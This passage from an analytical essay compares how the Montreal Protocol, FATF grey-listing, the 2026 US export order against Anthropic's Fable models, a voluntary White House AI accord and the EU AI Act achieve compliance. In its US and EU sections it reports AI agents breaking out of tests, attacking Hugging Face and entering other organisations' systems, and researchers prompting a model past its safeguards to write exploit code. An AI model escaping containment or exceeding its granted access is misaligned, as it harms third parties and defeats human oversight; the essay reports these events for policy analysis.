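Eastern China accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. The other sources remain unidentified because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect them. The method is also slow. Emissions rose around 2013, and the first paper on the rise came out in 2018. Monitoring detects only gas that has escaped, and most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam, which will leak it for decades. Production may therefore have been two to four times as large as the extra emissions.

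CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the episode the treaty's first known substantive violation. The parties did not restrict China's trade in response. Foreign scientists exposed the problem, and Chinese officials dealt with it. China had accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC plants and had a reputation to protect among the treaty's parties. The threat of trade measures may also have influenced Beijing, but there is little evidence either way.

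Similar disputes continue. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, lists the gaps between measured and reported emissions among the more contentious subjects at the parties' 2025 meeting, and KT Press describes one for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, at the 2026 meeting. Measurement is also of limited use when the emissions are legal. The treaty exempts controlled gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5 percent to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) summarises new research estimating that about 3.6 percent escapes. The use of these gases to make other chemicals grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

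### Blacklists without a treaty

The FATF is not based on a treaty, and it can't fine anyone. It has about 40 members and a small secretariat in Paris. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies. Under these standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and ensure that authorities can find out who really owns a company.

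Experts from other governments compare each country's laws with the Recommendations, then visit for two or three weeks to judge how well the laws work in practice. A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF's members, who decide by consensus, put it on the grey list and agree an action plan with its government. South Africa went on the list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete, and came off in October 2025 after reviewers had visited to check its progress. The worst cases, North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, are on the black list. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two, such as restricting dealings with their banks, and to apply extra checks to Myanmar.

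The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) asks for no penalty against the countries on its grey list, but banks react to a listing anyway. Most banks cannot settle dollar payments themselves, so they hold an account with a correspondent bank, often in New York, that does it for them. The correspondent has to satisfy its own regulator that the money is clean. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay the American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. After that, a bank with a few small clients in a newly listed country might well demand more paperwork, charge more, or close the accounts. The European Union also puts most grey-listed countries on its own list, and EU banks must by law check customers from those countries more closely.

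The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement" in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). The banks save money by leaving and aren't trying to punish anyone, so the usual doubt about whether a state will bear the cost of its own sanctions hardly arises. But the arrangement still involves coercion, because American regulators can fine a bank in New York or revoke its licence, and the bank's fear of them puts pressure on a government they have no power to command.

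### What a listing costs

The most cited estimate comes from Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 percent of GDP. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6 percent.

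These estimates are very large, since many developing countries don't receive much more than 7.6 percent of GDP from abroad in an ordinary year. The true effect is probably smaller, because the FATF lists countries for being badly governed in some respect, which also deters investors, and statistical controls can remove only measured differences.

Payments data show a smaller effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records for 2004 to 2014 from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It found that after a grey-listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 7 to 10 percent, while the number it sent didn't change. Other researchers, looking at lending between banks, have found no clear average effect of blacklisting. A study for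 the Pakistani think tank Tabadlab gave a much larger estimate, attributing $38 billion in lost output between 2008 and 2019 to repeated grey-listing, but it covered only Pakistan, which had many other economic troubles in those years.

The burden of financial exclusion falls unevenly. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. These countries are often poor, and their citizens depend on correspondent banks for remittances and trade. Small markets suffer most because a bank that earns little there has no reason to find out which customers are honest. The FATF acknowledged part of the problem in October 2024. It said it would normally leave the least developed countries out of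 the process that leads to listing, and would give those it did review two years to improve instead of the usual one.

### New laws and old money

Listing does get countries to pass laws. An earlier version of the blacklist, used between 2000 and 2006, named 23 countries and territories, and all of them had changed their rules enough to be removed by the end of that period. In 2012 the FATF threatened to suspend Turkey, a member, unless it passed a proper law against terrorist financing by 22 February 2013. The Turkish parliament passed one two weeks before the deadline. Morse's statistical work also found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing up to standard sooner than unlisted countries.

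It is much harder to show that criminals launder less money. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but 97 percent of the countries assessed scored low or moderate on how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering in practice. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that the authorities seized less than 1 percent of laundered money. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimates that the whole system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs businesses more than a hundred times the sums recovered. Pol counts only confiscated money, so his figure misses any crime that the rules deter. Nobody has a good measure of that deterrence, because outsiders can't sample laundered money as they can sample the air for ozone-depleting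 gases.

The Recommendations require firms that set up companies for a fee to establish who the customer is. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this rule directly for *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. Quoting the international standard in the email made no clear difference. Surprisingly, firms in tax havens, which the blacklists had targeted for years, were stricter than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest.

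This is some of the best evidence that outside pressure can change what firms do as well as what parliaments enact. It also shows that the pressure is applied unequally. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency of company ownership, but never grey-listed it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's reporting requirement. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but by late 2025 it had not put Russia on either its grey list or its black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

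### Why firms and governments gave way

CFC makers could sell substitutes instead. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, was already developing them when it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Durwood Zaelke, an environmental lawyer quoted in Mint, says that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes. Without a shared deadline, a company that switched early would have had to sell a more expensive gas in competition with cheaper CFCs. There were also few producers, so each government had only a handful of plants to license and monitor.

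This supports the objection that the Montreal Protocol cost too little to prove much. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, largely by preventing skin cancer. On the same figures, the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if no other country had cut CFCs. In Downs and colleagues' terms, such an agreement is shallow for its richest member, so good compliance is unsurprising. The agreement was deeper for Russia, which had no substitutes of its own and complied late, with outside funding.

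The FATF's record has a similar explanation. A government gains almost nothing by refusing to pass a law, and reviewers will certainly notice if the law is missing, so even a moderate penalty is enough to get it passed. A financial centre that earns part of its income from dirty money would lose far more by turning that money away, and reviewers who visit for three weeks will often fail to notice whether it does. The threat of the same penalty may therefore do little to reduce laundering.

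Both regimes also controlled access to something most countries needed. By the early 1990s the parties to the Montreal Protocol included nearly all the main markets for refrigerators, and a few dozen banks clear most international dollar payments. A government that has found another way to trade has less to fear from exclusion. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the FATF's black list for years without meeting its demands. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most dollar business, and before the war of 2026 it sold most of its oil to China, partly through small Chinese banks that had no dollar business to lose.

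## The United States in 2026: a voluntary accord and an export-control order

The Montreal Protocol and the FATF could influence companies only through governments or banks. The United States can deal directly with most of the leading AI developers because they are American companies subject to its courts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone that evening. In September President Trump and executives from six companies signed an accord on safety controls that sets no penalty for breaking it.

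### Testing by consent

Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test their models since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the tests, which can take place before a model's public release. By then the government was worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

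On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework based on it. As *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the plan, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify, give the government up to 30 days of early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model before the public. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

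### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive told officials about the findings, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

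The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The models were unavailable worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

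The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list, which can take months. But it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice, effective immediately, that the company needs a licence to export a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The letter also covered foreigners in the United States, because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is a crime that can bring up to 20 years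 in prison, so Anthropic had strong reason to comply while it disputed the letter.

The order was open to challenge on several grounds. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the ban covered every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, but only an export can violate them. Fable's users type questions and receive answers, and never see the weights or the code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

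The department could reply that a model's answers reveal the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. The Harvard article counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the version its programmers wrote. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. However, the letter named the two models and not any category of answer.

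A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic had complied. Anthropic obeyed before any court could consider legal doubts about the order, whereas in 1842 such doubts had stopped British captains from raiding slaving stations.

### What the order achieved

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that recalling models on this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

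Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order removed little danger. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems and gave Chinese competitors a chance to gain ground.

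Anthropic did change its behaviour. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June the department allowed listed American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day, after an absence of nineteen days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises.

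The threat is credible because the department has carried it out once, but the government has reason to avoid a long ban. Rozenshtein observed in June that the government also wanted a quick settlement, since a lengthy ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A threat to withdraw a model for three weeks may win concessions on testing, but it would be less persuasive if a company expected to lose far more by complying than by waiting for the government to give in.

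### A licence in all but name

It was unclear at first whether the administration was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded from the delay that the administration was not singling Anthropic out, and titled his article *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

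Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes the same view in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, a law and national security publication. He gave his reasons two months earlier in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to the delay just after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

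Conner is right that a developer would now be unwise to launch a leading model against the government's wishes, but a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, and outsiders can see neither here. The administration finished the testing framework in early August and kept it private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House called in the large AI companies that week to clear up confusion over the rules, and that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. By mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

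Secrecy makes the system easier to abuse. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. Secrecy also makes compliance harder, because a company cannot design a model to meet a standard it has not seen. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block releases. A few days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, with protections against political favouritism.

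### The accord of 29 September

The accord's full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access.

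The text fits on one page and describes four layers of controls. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. None of the layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one.

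The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties, and assigns no agency to supervise it, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord sets no qualifications for one, and nobody has to publish the results. The accord also includes no instructions for the board committee if the auditor finds a serious problem.

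A former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States compares the accord with that committee's agreements in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When a foreign investment raises security concerns, the committee can require the companies to accept conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord fails this test in its main sentence, in which the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator would delete "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards.

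This reading is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later line in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That is a promise, though a vague one. The negotiator's stronger complaint is that the accord leaves the companies with the same commercial reasons to push ahead as before.

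Supporters see the vagueness as a reasonable way to start. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, with some questions unanswered. The best case for the vagueness is in the Mondaq analysis, which argues that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date, whereas a duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them could last for years, and that banks and public companies already have such duties. The accord itself suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

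| | Order of 12 June | Accord of 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who could detect a violation | Any foreigner who tried to use the models | The company's own staff, board and chosen auditor |
| Who could respond | The Commerce Department and federal prosecutors | No named body |
| What a response cost | Customers worldwide lost both models for nearly three weeks | Nothing, since the accord provides for no response |
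| Whether behaviour changed | Yes, within hours | Hard to tell from outside |

Some of what the accord asks for was already under way. On 12 September Amodei had promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, on the same footing as its employees, to check its safety measures and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also committed his company to independent safety auditors. Both promises came before the accord, so they are poor evidence that it changed anything. They fit Downs and colleagues' warning about good compliance with shallow agreements. A signatory that had no plans for an outside auditor would be a better test, because the accord asks more of it.

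### Why slowing down alone is hard

By September the heads of several of these companies were saying publicly that AI development was too fast. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed a statement asking the government to help build tools for slowing it down if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should slow down so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk agreed within hours (AFP, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

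Sacks replied that the labs can slow down without anyone's permission if they want to, and he took their appeals to the government as requests for protection from competition. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* contrasts this with Amodei's answer that the companies would need at least a waiver from competition law to slow down together.

Sacks is right that no law stops a single company from pausing, but a company that pauses bears the losses itself, while the benefit depends on what its rivals do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would be better off stopping together. Anthropic has argued that a lone pause would change who leads the field without giving society time to deliberate, and could leave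 everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. This argument may be correct, though it also suits a company that wants to stay in front. In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months, and none did.

An agreement between the companies would address the doubt about rivals, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including deals between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks very much like such a deal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, analyzes a scheme in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself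 whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but each has little assurance that the others will stop too. Written commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make the pause more dependable, but they would also give a plaintiff evidence of an illegal agreement.

The companies could justify the pause on safety grounds, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic risks from AI. Even so, companies would have to consider the risk of years of lawsuits and triple damages. A promise from the administration not to sue would not remove that risk, because state attorneys general and private parties can also bring cases. Congress could remove it by requiring the pause, because companies that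 obey a law are not conspiring.

Trump rejected the September appeals for a slowdown, writing that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president and that only China would gain from slowing down.

Two companies have nevertheless stopped some work on their own. OpenAI paused training after its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Altman said that the incident had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, and that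 it has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it is better at spotting misuse.

Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". He estimated that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American lab, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, but those releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show whether rivals will follow it.

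Amodei's essay also suggests how much further a company might go if its competitors had to do the same. AI already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and he fears that models will soon be able to build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic therefore waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

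Smaller companies have their own objection. Aidan Gomez, who founded the AI lab Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms should set the rules for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, similarly thinks Amodei's proposed law would let the incumbents write rules that only they could afford to follow. He also makes the criticism, a fair one after the events of June, that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length without saying how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

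### What national power adds to an international rule

An international inspectorate could ask a company to withdraw a model, but the June order shows that the United States can force a company to do so the same evening. If the American government joined a treaty and wanted to honor it, other countries would not need their own means of forcing Anthropic or OpenAI to comply. Brazil suppressed the slave trade after 1850 in much the same way, using its own police. It had hardly enforced its earlier ban, so other parties to an AI treaty would want evidence that the United States was willing to act as well as able to.

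The legal powers used in June would also cover only part of what most proposed treaties require. Export law let the department restrict who could use the finished models. Anthropic kept the weights, and the order did not require it to stop training. Barring foreign researchers from a company's models could slow its work considerably, but a cap on training would need a different law. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls also lose most of their effect once a developer publishes a model's weights. The order did nothing about Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that could reproduce the same exploit.

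Foreign governments had reason to worry about the episode. Their citizens lost access to Fable because of a secret letter about a danger that the American government never publicly specified. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. If other countries respond by building up their own frontier AI developers, any later agreement will have to cover more companies and will need the support of more governments.

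Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, which is roughly what an international inspectorate would do. If the secret framework restricts sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, such testing would need American permission, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the US government was enforcing a common standard or protecting American companies.

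The Atlantic Council wants Congress to create a clear process for restricting a model, partly because the next president could undo an executive measure as easily as the current one made it. A public law would let other governments read the criteria and see when Washington failed to apply them, though they would still have no way to compel it to.

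## The EU AI Act: fines and market access for foreign developers

The European Union has about 450 million consumers but few frontier AI developers. Most of the companies that its AI Act targets have their headquarters and data centres in the United States or China, where European officials cannot send police or shut anything down. But they can set conditions for selling AI models in Europe, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break them. The Commission has coercive power inside the EU, where courts and police back its decisions, but a developer based elsewhere can give up its European customers and keep operating.

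### Duties and the threshold

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and applies to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission, each provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The Act doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

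The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities don't justify it, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). *Article 51* of the Act also lets the Commission add models below the threshold and revise the threshold itself, which makes the rule more flexible than a number fixed in a treaty. But the Commission has no monitoring equipment in American data centres, so it relies on the developer to report, within two weeks, that a model has passed the threshold or is going to.

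These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and depended on developers' goodwill in the meantime. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, and the Commission welcomed the offer, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* points out that it could not have demanded access. The Commission waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

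### From suspicion to penalty

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was adding 38 staff when its new powers began, according to Fortune (2026). A case might start with a developer's own incident report, a complaint from a business that builds on the model, or a message through the Office's whistleblower tool. The case can then go through the steps below, though the Commission may skip some.

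| Step | What the Commission can do | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Complete and truthful replies |
| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | Access to the model |
| Corrective measures | Ask for safety fixes, or for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Action on the request |
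| Interim ban, in urgent cases | Keep the model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings | An end to sales in the EU |
| Formal proceedings | Send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply | Nothing |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Payment, or assets within reach |

The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, allow it to demand access to everything that the developer's own employees can use, including the source code, the model weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the testers do.

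If a developer refuses access to its model, officials can't take the model, but they can fine the developer. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing as for breaking the safety rules, so the Commission can penalise an uncooperative company without proving that its model is dangerous. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

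Fines are easy to collect only from companies with assets or business in Europe. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about €90 million in total. They have struggled to collect from Clearview, which has no European offices and disputes their authority. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to enforcement because both have offices in Dublin and many paying customers across the EU.

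The process can also be slow. The Commission took almost two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine the social network X under a different digital law. A frontier developer might replace its best model several times in that period.

### The fine and the market

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, earns a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps half of its European revenue after paying the costs of serving those customers. Then

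maximum fine = 3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

yearly cost of leaving the EU = 20% × €40 billion × 50% = €4 billion

Within four months, leaving would cost the developer more than the largest possible fine, so it would rather pay and stay. A company that sells little in Europe has less reason to stay. If the EU provided only 2 percent of the same turnover, leaving would cost €400 million a year, and the maximum fine would equal three years of European profits. Leaving would not cancel the fine, but a company with no European assets could try to ignore it, as Clearview has. On these assumptions, the maximum fine exceeds a year's European profits for any developer that earns less than 6 percent of its turnover in the EU.

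The fine may also be too small to deter a violation. Three percent of turnover is about eleven days' worldwide revenue. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of paying the maximum, it still expects to profit from a violation worth more than €600 million, and releasing a model a few weeks before a rival could easily be worth that much. A sales ban is the stronger threat because the Commission can keep it in place for as long as the violation lasts, and customers may move to a competitor in the meantime.

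The formula treats developers unequally. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that fines depend on the turnover of the whole corporate group. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, so a violation by its AI laboratory could cost it about $12 billion. The €15 million alternative applies to companies with turnover below €500 million and could ruin a small one.

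### The first inquiries

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission before they told the public. This was a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

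The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set that went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

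In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission had asked them whether the attacks affected organisations based in the EU. In public it said only that it was assessing their replies, and two days later Stanciuc (2026) reported the same in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

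More than four months after the disclosures, the Commission had asked questions and got answers. The American order against Anthropic took effect within hours but was secret, whereas the Commission must explain its findings and give the company time to reply. There is no sign yet that the Commission's questions have changed how either company tests its models. OpenAI did pause training, but in response to the attack.

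### Whether the Act covers a test

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. Zhang Ying (2026) argues on the Chinese site Huxiu that these provisions leave a gap, because the duties start when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's escaped models were still in internal testing. The Commission's guide, *Scope and objectives*, also says the Act doesn't cover research before release.

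A Commission official has replied that the Act does not apply during a test but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, calls this a broad reading that could lead to the first court battles over the Act. The text gives this reading little support, since a model that escapes has not been sold. The exemption for testing does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accident well.

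Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower argument, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research. Pistillo (2025) supports part of this argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noting that providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The Act's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also includes this duty. If an escaped model was already on sale, or went on sale later, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that the company had managed its risks badly. This is probably the Commission's strongest argument, but it would not apply to a model that the company never releases.

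Pistillo argues that the Act may also cover some unreleased models, because a company that uses a system in its own business has put it into service. But the Act refers to a company's "own use in the Union", so a system that engineers use only in San Francisco might not count. Pistillo also thinks that testing before such use is probably exempt. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a clearer law on frontier AI, SB 53, which explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The EU may have to go to court to establish that its Act imposes a similar duty.

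### How far a large market reaches

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world through its market. A company that must meet a strict European rule will often follow it everywhere if making two versions of a product costs more than making one. When the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports by the end of 2024, Apple put them on new iPhones worldwide. But when another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them only in Europe, because software can easily work differently in different countries.

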